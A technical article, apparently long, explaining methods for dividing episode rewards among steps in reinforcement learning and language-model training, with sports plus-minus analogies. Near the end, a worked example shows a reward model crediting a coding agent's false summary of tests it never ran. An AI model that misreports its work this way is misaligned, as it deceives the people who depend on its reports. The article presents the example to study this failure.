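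In one artificial task, only the first two of 20 moves affected the result, and most of the reward for choosing them correctly came at the end. RUDDER learned this task far faster than the alternatives, and its lead grew exponentially with the delay. On 52 Atari games, it learned faster than PPO alone on 32 and reached higher final scores on 29. The correct credit was known in the artificial task, but the test measured learning time rather than the accuracy of the credit. For Atari, the paper shows an episode of Bowling in which RUDDER assigns the reward to the moves that steer the ball.

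### Spreading the total evenly

A simpler assumption is that every step contributed equally unless the data show otherwise. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) use it in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*. They call the original problem ill-posed because a record contains far fewer episode totals than steps. Their method picks *K* of an episode's *T* steps at random, adds up their rewards, multiplies by *T*/*K* and compares the result with the true total *R*. On average over the random picks, the squared error for an episode is

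$$\Bigl(R-\sum_t r_t\Bigr)^2+\frac{T^2}{K}\Bigl(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Bigr)\mathrm{Var}(r_t)$$

The first term is the ordinary error in the total. The second penalises differences between the step rewards within an episode. When *K* = *T*, the second term disappears and the method becomes a regression on totals, like adjusted plus-minus. When *K* = 1, each step receives the average of *R*/*T* over all episodes that contain it. This is equivalent to raw plus-minus, so a harmless step that usually accompanies good ones scores well, as Luguentz Dort did when he played beside Gilgeous-Alexander.

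Ren and colleagues set *K* to 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Suppose a 1,000-step episode has a return of 1, all earned by a single step. On this episode, a reward model that correctly credits only that step has a loss of 14.6, one that gives every step zero has a loss of 1, and one that splits the return evenly has a loss of 0. Other episodes can still lead the model to credit the right step, but the penalty on uneven splits makes this harder.

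On simulated walking and running tasks, the method generally beat both RUDDER and a pure even split, and removing the penalty worsened results on most of them. The assumption suits these tasks because nearly every movement of a running robot adds some distance. Ren and colleagues built the episode totals by adding up the simulator's own step rewards, so they knew the correct division of each total, but they mainly compared the trained policies' scores.

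### Attention as a guide to importance

RUDDER and its successor start from a known total reward. With verdicts, the total has to be guessed, and researchers have looked for other clues to which steps people cared about. One is attention, the weights a transformer (the architecture behind language models) uses to combine information from different positions.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) assume in *Preference Transformer* that a few moments decide a person's verdict. One part of their network reads a segment in order and gives each step a reward *r*, based on everything up to that step. Another part looks at the whole segment and gives each step a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1. The log-odds of the verdict are then the difference between two weighted sums:

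$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum_t w^1_t r^1_t-\sum_t w^2_t r^2_t$$

Kim and colleagues gave the verdicts themselves. On four maze tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained on this model's rewards scored an average of 49.4, compared with 20.2 for ordinary summed step rewards and 58.8 for the true reward. A baseline that used the history but no weights scored 24.3. On robot-arm tasks the gain was small, 74.7 compared with 72.8. They also inspected the credit by eye on example segments, where the weights rose sharply as the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

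However, the policy doesn't use those weights, because it trains on *r* alone. The verdicts constrain only the product of weight and reward. A step with weight 0.5 and reward 1 affects the verdict as much as a step with weight 0.25 and reward 2, but the policy receives twice as much reward for the second. Good maze scores show that the rewards were useful, but they give little evidence about whether the weights were right.

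Verma and Metcalf take their weights from a world model, a transformer that predicts the next situation from past ones. They assume that people judging a segment attend to the steps that best predict what follows. Each step's target is its attention weight times the segment's predicted return, and the training loss adds a penalty for the squared difference between the step's predicted reward and its target. With a predicted return of 2 and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the targets are 0.2, 1.4 and 0.4. Because attention weights are never negative, a near-accident in a good segment gets a positive target, which is large if the near-accident helps predict what follows.

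With verdicts from a simulated judge, the method raised the average success rate on robot-arm tasks from 0.56 to 0.66 and the normalised score on movement tasks from 0.48 to 0.59. An even split did about as well as the baseline, which suggests that the choice of steps mattered. When the penalty completely outweighed the verdicts, the agent learned nothing. The simulated judge used a hand-written reward, so the true step values were available here too. But the paper's "reward recovery" is the trained policy's return under that reward, which doesn't compare individual steps.

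### Averaging over subsets of a response

Attention-based credit, a 2024 method for language models, divides the reward model's score among the tokens according to the attention in that model's final layer. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *SCAR* that this credit cannot be negative and tends to concentrate at the end of the text. In their example, a large share goes to the closing full stop.

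They use the Shapley value instead, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. The players are spans of text, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The value *v*(*S*) of a set of spans is the reward model's score for the response with all other spans blanked out. A span's credit is the average amount it adds to the score:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

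The factorials give the average over every order in which the *N* spans could be added. For example, an answer to why pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain might consist of span A, "Water boils at a lower temperature there", span B, "because the air pressure is lower", and span C, "and I am completely certain of this". The reward model might give 3 to A alone, 0 to B alone, 3 to C alone, 6 to A with B, 6 to A with C, 3 to B with C, and 9 to the full answer.

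| Order of arrival | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **1.5** | **3** |

The reason in B adds 3 points only when the claim it explains, in A, is also present, so A and B share those points equally. The three credits add up to 9.

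This example needs eight scores. Thirty spans would need about a billion, so Cao and colleagues group the text by its grammar and use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of spans. They must also assume that the reward model can score text with spans missing. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for a checker that looks only at the final answer.

Compared with undivided credit, SCAR raised the average reward from 6.86 to 9.27 for film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for following instructions. Language models acting as judges preferred its summaries in 61.2% of comparisons and its responses to instructions in 56.3%. An even split also beat undivided credit on film reviews, at 7.73, but did worse on instructions, at 6.17. Some of SCAR's gain on film reviews may therefore come from more frequent rewards. These tests measure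 the finished text, and none compares a span's credit with an independently known value.

### Probing a trained reward model

Other methods assume that a trained reward model already contains the right division of credit, which only has to be extracted. *RED* (2024) redistributes the score for a whole response over its tokens. It improved on PPO and another standard algorithm, as measured by average reward and win rate, in question answering, summarisation and a task that balances helpfulness against harm.

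Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use such a probe in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. They start from a process reward model, which scores single steps of reasoning, and estimate how much a step's score would change if a meaningless padding token replaced one of its tokens. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they approximate all the changes at once from the gradient, which measures how the score responds to small changes in each token's numerical representation.

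They then discard the signs of the tokens' influences and turn the sizes into shares of the total. If *R* is the step's score and *w* is a token's share, the token's reward is *R*(1 + 0.5*w*). Suppose *R* is 0.8 and three tokens have influences of +0.3, −0.6 and +0.1, measured by replacing each token. The tokens' rewards are then 0.92, 1.04 and 0.84. The second token gets the largest reward even though it lowered the score of a good step.

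Keeping the signs of the token rewards made the results worse. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 48.0% with outcome rewards alone and 50.6% when every token also received its step's score. It reached 53.8% with unsigned token rewards and 52.6% with signed ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that an imbalance between positive and negative terms caused the drop. The more accurate version gives some tokens credit with the wrong sign by the method's own measure, so its higher accuracy is poor evidence that the token credit is right. The result also depends on the replacement token. With the marker that ends a response, accuracy fell to 50.3%, slightly below the 50.6% reached by giving every token its step's score.

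### Rewards from changes in probability

The implied rewards of direct preference optimisation can be calculated without a probe, because the loss already contains a term for each token. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token's implied reward is *β* log 2, or 0.69*β*, and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 gives −0.69*β*. Dividing the verdict this way assumes that fitting the whole response changes the probabilities mostly at the tokens responsible for the result.

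Developers have since applied this to reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues describe two such methods. PRIME trains a second language model on whether final answers were correct and uses its log-probability ratios as token rewards, while SPRO takes the ratios from the policy itself. Starting from the same model, average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks was 33.5% with undivided credit, 36.0% with PRIME, 38.4% with SPRO and 40.7% with Wu and colleagues' own method. They object that SPRO's ratio measures how far the policy has moved from its reference copy, not whether a step is correct.

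Lafuente-Mercado (2026) found a case in which the ratios did not help. The experiments in *ARCA* use low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory by training small added matrices while the original model stays fixed. When each token was weighted by the size of its log-ratio, the credit was so concentrated that only about 5.5% of the tokens effectively counted. The model then solved 56.5% of 200 test problems, compared with 62.0% with equal weights. A difference of 11 problems in a single training run doesn't refute the approach, but the concentration suggests that the credit can depend on how a developer trains the model.

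### Tasks with many turns

These ideas are now used mainly for agents. Zhang counts 56 core methods for assigning credit in language-model training between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of which deal at least partly with agents. Many divide the result among turns instead of tokens, or work backwards from the finished task.

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) assume that a language model already knows enough about the world to identify which earlier events explain an outcome. They give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the finished episode, and it lists the relevant events with a weight for each. Suppose an agent in a survival game earns 1 point for making an iron pickaxe, and the model gives a weight of 0.6 to finding iron and 0.2 to building a furnace. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, finding iron receives 0.75 of the point and building the furnace receives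 0.25. The procedure can then pass the furnace's share back to collecting stone without changing the total.

The test of the new method used Crafter, a game of this kind, with all rewards moved to the end of the episode and credit passed back by one stage. PPO alone stayed near random play. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the new method scored about twice as high as LaRe, an earlier method in which a language model helps construct the reward. This is good evidence that outside knowledge can make a distant reward usable. The explanations could also be checked directly against Crafter's recipes, which determine the materials each tool requires, but the test compared game scores instead.

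### Explaining a score and explaining an outcome

Several of these methods guarantee that the step rewards add up to the right total, but many divisions have the same total, so the guarantee doesn't support any particular one. In the cup example, predictions of 0, 1 and 1 would give all the credit to carrying the cup, and the sum would still be 1. Shapley values add up for any scoring function, including a bad one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both prove that their redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged, but the shaping that gave the largest reward to the bad grip also left it unchanged.

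Shapley values and token probes give information about the reward model. In the pasta example, the assurance "I am completely certain of this" earns 3 of the 9 points. Perhaps the correct answers in the training comparisons usually sounded confident, so the reward model learned to reward confidence. In that case, the Shapley value correctly explains the score, even though the assurance did nothing to make the answer true. An undivided score would also favour the assurance, but dividing the score cannot remove that mistake, and it attaches a reward directly to the phrase.

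Attention weights are a less direct guide even to the score. By the final layer of a transformer, the position of a full stop can hold information from the whole sentence, so a large weight there does not necessarily mean the full stop mattered. In Verma and Metcalf's method, the weights come from a world model, a network trained to predict movement without using any verdicts. They acknowledge that what is important for the world model's predictions may not be important to a given person.

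Finding what a step contributed to an outcome requires comparing the step with an alternative. In the procedure Zhang describes, one restores the situation just before the step, takes a different action, lets the same policy finish the task, and compares the average results. Without such a comparison, it may be impossible to tell from a record of text, actions and outcomes even whether a step helped or harmed.

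Suppose an agent places orders through a server. Half the time, a status light shows that the server is busy, and the agent sends the order twice. Otherwise it sends the order once. The order always succeeds, and the log doesn't record the light. In one possible case, a single request would have failed on the busy server and a second would have been harmless on the idle one, so sending twice raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. In another, a single request would always have been enough and a second would have ruined the order on the idle server, so sending twice lowers the chance by 50 points. Both cases produce the same log, so no method of dividing the reward can distinguish them. To find out which is true, someone would have to restore the server to its earlier state and try the other action, which is rarely possible once a real order has gone out.

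## The view that steps must be judged directly or left undivided

The server agent's log recorded every order and every result, but nobody could tell from it whether sending an order twice helped. Sceptics think that verdicts on whole episodes often leave a learner in the same position. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while marking each step of a 50-step episode as right or wrong can take 50 bits. More verdicts help only if they depend noticeably on the step being judged. Otherwise, the step's credit rests on an assumption that the data cannot correct.

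Some sceptics therefore want process supervision, in which people, or models standing in for them, judge each step directly. Others would assign credit only to whole episodes.

### How the signal from an early step fades

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) puts this argument in a mathematical form that covers both factories and chains of reasoning. An item passes through *H* stages, and only a test at the end shows whether it works. Along the way it has a hidden grade, such as good or defective. Suppose stage *t* may be faulty, and the later stages work the same way whether or not it is. The problem is to determine how many final test results it takes to tell whether stage *t* is faulty.

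Just after stage *t*, a working stage produces one mix of grades, *P*, and a faulty stage produces another, *Q*. Emadi measures how different they are by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z\frac{\bigl(P(z)-Q(z)\bigr)^2}{Q(z)}$$

Here *z* runs over the grades, and Δ² is the divergence just after stage *t*. Each later stage blurs the difference, because it damages some good items and repairs some defective ones. The contraction rate *η* is the largest share of the divergence that can survive one stage:

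$$\eta=\max_{P\neq Q}\frac{\chi^2(PK\,\|\,QK)}{\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

*PK* and *QK* are the two mixes one stage later. Suppose a working stage leaves 90% of items good and a faulty one leaves 50%, and a second stage then randomly flips the grade of one item in ten. The shares of good items become 82% and 50%, and the divergence falls from 0.64 to 0.41. The contraction rate of the second stage is 0.64. A lower rate means the signal fades faster.

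By the end of the line, at most *η*^(*H*−*t*)Δ² of the divergence remains. If *ε* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm plus the acceptable chance of a miss, the number of final results needed is at least

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

This number grows exponentially with the distance from the end. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, beyond which *n* final results cannot reveal a fault:

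$$H_{\mathrm{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Emadi's main example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, a contraction rate of 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. The critical horizon is the logarithm of 2,000 (10,000 × 0.2) divided by the logarithm of 1/0.85, or 7.60/0.163, which is about 47 stages (48 with *ε* = 0.1). Faults in the first couple of stages fall beyond that horizon. With a contraction rate of 0.90, the horizon would be 72 stages, longer than the line.

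A few thousand more wafers would bring the two missed stages within the horizon. At *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives about 13,700 wafers to reach the start of this line, but about 46 million for a line of 100 stages.

Running several continuations from the same point provides less information when their results are correlated. If the correlation is *ρ*, *W* continuations are equivalent to only *W*/(1 + (*W* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.2, 500 continuations are equivalent to about five. On grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, which means that any number of continuations is equivalent to at most about two independent ones. This limit applies to averages over many starting points. For a fixed starting point, separately sampled continuations are independent, and running more of them improves the estimate of its value.

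### Why the polynomial bounds survive

Jia and colleagues proved that the data needed to learn from totals grows only polynomially with episode length if coverage is good. Emadi argues that this result does not apply to deep sequential processes because their coverage worsens exponentially. Suppose a model gets each of 50 reasoning steps right 80% of the time, and each situation includes all the text so far. The model then produces a fully correct solution about once in 70,000 attempts. A policy that always reasons correctly therefore has a coverage figure of about 70,000, and multiplying a polynomial bound by that number leaves only a weak guarantee.

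The results would be compatible even with good coverage, because they concern different errors. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's average return, while Emadi asks whether one particular stage is faulty. At the critical horizon for 10,000 wafers, the remaining divergence is about 1/10,000, so the fault changes the pass rate on a pass-or-fail test by at most half a percentage point. A manufacturer who wants more working wafers loses little by missing one such fault, although many of them together could matter. The fading signal matters more to someone who cares about the step itself, such as someone who wants a model's reasoning to be sound even when its answer is right.

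*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a task where the return is also worse. Existing algorithms solve the task easily when each step has a reward, but learning from outcomes alone can fail badly, even though the learner chooses which episodes to try.

### Where to put checkpoints

A judgement halfway through an episode shortens the distance the signal has to travel. If all stages have the same contraction rate, Emadi proves that evenly spaced checkpoints are best for the stage that is hardest to assess. A single checkpoint at stage 25 of the semiconductor line leaves no stage more than 25 steps from a test, which reduces the minimum number of wafers from about 13,700 to about 240. At Emadi's prices of $10 for a final test and $50 for an inspection, the cost falls from about $137,000 to about $14,000.

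If the rates differ, the best plan is to start at the beginning and place each checkpoint as late as the number of samples allows. In another example, a customer has 50 contacts with a company, and the signal fades quickly over the first 11 and slowly afterwards. One checkpoint is enough, and it belongs after contact 16 instead of in the middle. To keep the number of samples polynomial, the number of checkpoints has to grow at least in proportion to *H*/log *H*, almost as fast as the episode length *H*.

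In reward learning, a checkpoint can be a verdict on part of an episode. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode into *m* equal segments and ask for a thumbs up or down on each. Their bound on the reward lost while learning contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where *r*max is the largest possible step reward. For 20 steps and an *r*max of 0.5, this factor is about 148 with one verdict per episode, 12 with two and 3.5 with four. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. As in the earlier bounds for verdicts, the cause is that nearly certain answers reveal little.

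If people could report the sum of the rewards in each segment instead, the best achievable loss would hardly depend on the number of segments. Finer feedback is therefore most valuable when people give a verdict rather than a sum. Du and colleagues also consider segments easier to judge than single steps, because a person can assess how a driver gets through an intersection more easily than one turn of the wheel.

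### Process supervision in mathematics

Mathematics was a natural place to try judging every step, because a reader can often check a line without knowing the final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that process supervision, which judges each step, and supervision of final answers led to similar final performance on grade-school problems.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. They stopped at the first mistake because labelling later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Without an answer key, finding the first mistake also takes about as much work as deciding whether the solution is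 correct. The training set contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, the team chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

The test was best-of-*N* selection. A model generated *N* solutions to each problem, with *N* as high as 1,860, and a reward model chose one. The process-supervised model scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat an outcome-supervised model and a majority vote at every *N*, and its lead grew with *N*. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

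The large models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the kind of supervision varied. A large reward model supplied the labels instead of humans, and step labels again produced the better reward model. This is strong evidence that step labels contain useful information that outcome labels lack. It doesn't show how a policy trained on the step scores would behave, because the team deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged.

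### Human, automatic and model-written labels

Few developers can afford 800,000 human labels. The usual automatic substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, the method mentioned above of finishing the task several times from each step. Another is to ask a language model to judge each step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained reward models on all three kinds of label. For the Monte Carlo labels, they generated eight completions from each step and counted the step as correct if at least one reached the right answer. They tested how well each reward model found the first wrong step in a solution, or recognised that there was none, and how well it chose among eight solutions.

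| Source of step labels | Training samples | Score for finding the first error | Accuracy choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data, but worst for choosing solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Choosing one of these counts as a success, so a reward model that penalises the fault scores lower. On such solutions, the model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a model trained on an earlier Monte Carlo dataset. The differences in selection are also small, and a majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%.

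A Monte Carlo label measures how promising the situation is after a step, so the method still uses the final result to judge every step. A capable model can recover from a mistake, so a wrong step can get a good label. Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only the solutions for which Monte Carlo estimation and a language model gave the same location for the error. The remaining data, about 40% of the original, worked about as well as the full set of model-written labels.

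Even then, human labels were no longer the upper limit, since OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on the same test without special training in finding errors. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still reports that automatic step labels can lag behind human labels and model judgements, so the quality of the judging model matters.

*PRO-Step* (2026) reports that human reviewers agreed with 84% of model-written step labels in 50 episodes from agents that search for information. It also reports that a stronger model was slightly stricter than the original labeller. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports 86% accuracy on 100 cases for agents that analyse data, and an agreement score of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

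A judge's raw agreement with human labels can be misleading when most steps are fine. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 5,634 steps by agents operating computers and phones, and only about 500 of these were errors. A judge that approved everything would agree with about nine labels in ten, so the paper uses a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Its best setup for judging steps scored 74.9 on whole episodes but only 45.7 on wrong steps. It missed more than half of the errors, and about half of the steps it flagged were fine. The benchmark deliberately favours episodes whose outcome is hard to see, so ordinary episodes may be easier, but a second opinion on the steps is most useful in these harder cases.

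### Asking people for their reasons

People usually know more about their choice than the choice itself shows, so another option is to ask them why they made it. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated robot driving around obstacles. For each of 350 comparisons, a person chose the better drive and selected reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model had to predict both the choice and the reasons.

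With a small weight on the learned reward, adding reasons raised the share of successful drives from 66.7% to 73.3%. In a blind comparison, three people favoured the robot in 65% of their choices, up from 33%. However, a penalty on large and rapidly changing step rewards did as well without any reasons, at 75.0% and 68%. With a larger weight, the penalty alone reached 81.7% success, and adding reasons to it lowered this to 73.3%. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the reasons supplied information the simpler method lacked.

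One explanation is that the reasons apply to the whole drive. The reward model averages its internal description of all steps before predicting the reasons, so "safe clearance" indicates what mattered but not when. A description of a specific fault is closer to a step label. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), people compare two responses, mark whether each one leaks sensitive information or omits something necessary, and write down what it leaked or omitted. A language model that scores new responses to the same prompt can read these notes. Someone who has already found the leak can describe it in a sentence, which takes much less work than labelling every step.

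### Steps that are expensive or hard to judge

The most obvious objection to process supervision is that it takes too much compute. Running eight completions from every step of a 50-step episode adds 400 runs. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, consider this impractical for long reasoning. In the failed solutions they examined, more than 60% of first errors came after step 50, so checking only the beginning would miss most of them. They instead give the model its own failed solution and a correct reference solution, and ask it to find the first error and write a replacement for that step.

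On problems that a small model had failed in all 128 attempts, continuing from the replacement step raised its success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%. Without the reference solution, the rate was only 0.17%, so most of the gain came from outside knowledge. When Yang and colleagues deleted the supposedly wrong step and let the model try again from there, its success rate stayed at 0.07%. The replacement steps help, but their success doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure.

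Disagreement among judges is harder to remove with money. Reasonable people differ on whether an agent may book a table through one website when the user named another, an example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). On Wan and colleagues' benchmark, a human expert scored only 82.2 when measured against the human verdicts on whole episodes. Clear rules can settle some cases. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, Rosset and colleagues give it full marks for its conduct and record the task as a failure. They also write the criteria so that the agent doesn't lose points again at every later stage for one early mistake.

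Some steps can't be judged when they happen. Emadi gives the examples of a proof step that looks wrong but is valid in context and a component that works or fails only once assembled. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action is often unclear and has to be estimated from the outcome. It proposes programs that check whether a step meets a stated requirement, which avoids a fallible judge but covers only requirements someone can write down. Showing a judge the whole episode also helps, though the judge may then call a step good just because the episode ended well.

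A correct step is also not necessarily useful. In the earlier algebra example, restating the problem was correct but earned no credit. If a policy received a point for every correct step, it could collect points by restating the problem repeatedly, as the robot did by picking up the cup over and over. Direct judgements replace guesses about a step's quality with evidence, but a developer still has to decide how quality should count towards the reward.

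### Leaving the verdict undivided

The alternative is to treat a whole response as a single action. The person judged the response, so the response receives the score, and the question of how to divide it never arises. A language model still produces the response token by token, but this doesn't require a reward for each token. Write *R* for the score of an episode, *b* for a fixed baseline such as the average score, and *J* for the policy's expected score. The direction in which training should change the policy is

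$$\nabla J=\mathbb E\Bigl[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

The sum over tokens arises as it does in direct preference optimisation. Every token has the same multiplier, *R* − *b*, which follows from the mathematics and does not require assuming that all tokens contributed equally.

Suppose a response opens with one of two greetings, chosen at random, and then gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score, used as the baseline, is 0.5. Each greeting gets +0.5 in half of its responses and −0.5 in the other half, which averages to zero. A right answer always gets +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The greeting's credit is wrong in any single response, but the errors cancel over many fresh responses from the current policy, and the average update is the same as if every token had received its true advantage.

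Yang and colleagues object that undivided credit is noisy, because in an episode with hundreds of steps, the random credit given to irrelevant steps can overwhelm the signal from the few that mattered. Averaging out these errors takes more episodes, and each agent episode takes a lot of compute. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The model also learns nothing from undivided credit when all attempts at a problem fail, since every score then equals the average. In Yang and colleagues' data, this happened in more than 80% of the groups of attempts at the start of training on a set of Olympiad-level problems.

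For long episodes, one compromise is to update the policy on whole segments. If people compared two-second clips, the policy can receive one score per clip, so how the reward model divides reward within a clip has no effect. In the first cup example, a policy updated on the two whole episodes would learn the same thing from reward model A as from B. This protection covers only the recorded episodes. A and B disagree about the return of a handle grip followed by a drop, and leaving that return undivided doesn't correct the model that is wrong.

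A method can also judge each step and still leave the credit undivided. Wan and colleagues score every step of an agent's episode, add the average of these scores to the score for the whole episode, and give all steps the same advantage. An agent that makes fewer mistakes gets a higher total, but its good steps get no more credit than its bad ones. Across six combinations of model and task type, policies trained this way had a success rate on test tasks 3.3 percentage points higher than policies trained on hand-written success rules. The two methods also judged the whole episode differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

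## Can comparisons separate steps that occur together?

Henrik and Daniel Sedin are twin brothers who played ice hockey for the Vancouver Canucks. Macdonald (2010), in *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players*, rated them using three seasons of play in which both teams had the same number of players on the ice. Daniel spent 92% of his ice time with Henrik, and Henrik spent 83% of his with Daniel. Their ratings had standard errors of about 0.33 goals per 60 minutes, the highest of any regular player. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that chance alone would produce.) Ryan Getzlaf, who spent 83% of his time with one teammate, had the next highest, at 0.29.

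Daniel's rating was 0.71 and Henrik's was 0.42, a gap smaller than either standard error. The regression gave Henrik most of the credit for goals scored and Daniel most of the credit for goals prevented, although the twins were on the ice for mostly the same goals. Macdonald found Henrik's defensive rating strangely low, given how rarely opponents scored while he was playing.

The regression can separate the twins' ratings only by using the minutes when one played without the other, about 200 per season for Henrik and 85 for Daniel. For the minutes they played together, it uses only the sum of their ratings, so raising Henrik's by 0.3 and lowering Daniel's by 0.3 doesn't change any prediction for those minutes.

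*Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression* (Macdonald, 2012) describes the extreme case, in which two players always play together. Ordinary least squares then has no unique answer, because infinitely many pairs of ratings tie for the smallest total squared error. The paper also fits ratings to shots, which are about ten times as common as goals. This reduced the standard error of Daniel's attacking rating from 0.18 to 0.08, but more shots would not separate two players who are always on the ice together. Ridge regression, which Sill had already applied to basketball, returns a single answer only because it penalizes large ratings.

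Basketball ratings are uncertain too. Rosenbaum considered nine of the players in his top 20 surprising, and six of those nine had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points per 100 possessions. With a standard error of 4.3, a 95% confidence interval extends more than 8 points in each direction. For comparison, he estimated that replacing an average player with one of the five best improves a team by about 14 points. He thought the six might have made the list mostly by chance.

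Aaron Barzilai and Ilardi, who rated players for the first half of the 2007–08 season, list two separate problems. Most players usually appear with the same teammates, and even a full season has too few games. Steve Nash came first in their ratings, but they could not reliably distinguish him from Antawn Jamison, Dwight Howard or Kobe Bryant.

The second problem can occur even without twins. Jacobs (2026) notes in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* that teams use fairly stable rotations, so many players' columns in the regression are nearly combinations of other players' columns. If a centre always plays with exactly one of two guards, and neither guard plays without him, his column equals the sum of theirs. The regression then cannot find their individual ratings, even though no two of the three always play together.

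### An agent that always reports its tests

Suppose a programming agent either runs the tests and then writes a summary saying they passed, or does neither. To the person judging, running the tests is worth 1 and the summary is worth 0. A reward model trained on these episodes could divide the credit in any of these ways:

| Reward for running the tests | Reward for the summary | Return with both | Return with the summary alone |
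|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the episodes are otherwise equal, every row gives a 73% chance that the person will prefer the one with both steps. Every split that adds up to 1 therefore fits all the verdicts equally well. More data of the same kind would not show which split is right, and neither would testing on held-out comparisons, because the splits make identical predictions there too.

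As in the cup example, training changes free step rewards by equal amounts, so if both start at zero, both end at 0.5. The reward model then gives a reward of 0.5 to a summary that reports tests the agent never ran.

This error can stay hidden for a long time. Running the tests and writing the summary still earns 1, compared with 0.5 for the summary alone, so a policy that maximises the return does both. The error changes the policy's behaviour if the developer subtracts 0.6 for the time the tests take. Running the tests would still give the higher return under the correct rewards, at 0.4 against 0. But with the even split, doing both earns 0.4, while writing a false summary without running the tests earns 0.5.

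### Which differences a verdict can measure

The example follows a general rule. For comparison *i*, let the list *x*ᵢ record how many more times each kind of step occurs in one episode than in the other, and let *θ* be the list of step rewards. The log-odds of the verdict are then *θ*·*x*ᵢ, the sum of each reward multiplied by its difference in count. Now consider a pattern of changes to the rewards, *v*, such as "up 1 for the tests, down 1 for the summary". The information that the verdicts contain about this pattern is

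$$\mathrm{Info}(v)=\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)^2$$

where *P*ᵢ is the probability of choosing the first episode. In the example, *x* is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) whenever the episodes differ, and *v* is (1, −1). Their product is 0, so the information is 0 as well. Verdicts inform only those directions in which the paired episodes differ.

A step that occurs equally often in both episodes cancels out of the comparison. If the agent opens the same file once in every episode, more comparisons won't reveal whether opening it was useful. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons between 50-step episodes contains 100,000 steps, but it can determine at most 1,000 independent combinations of step rewards.

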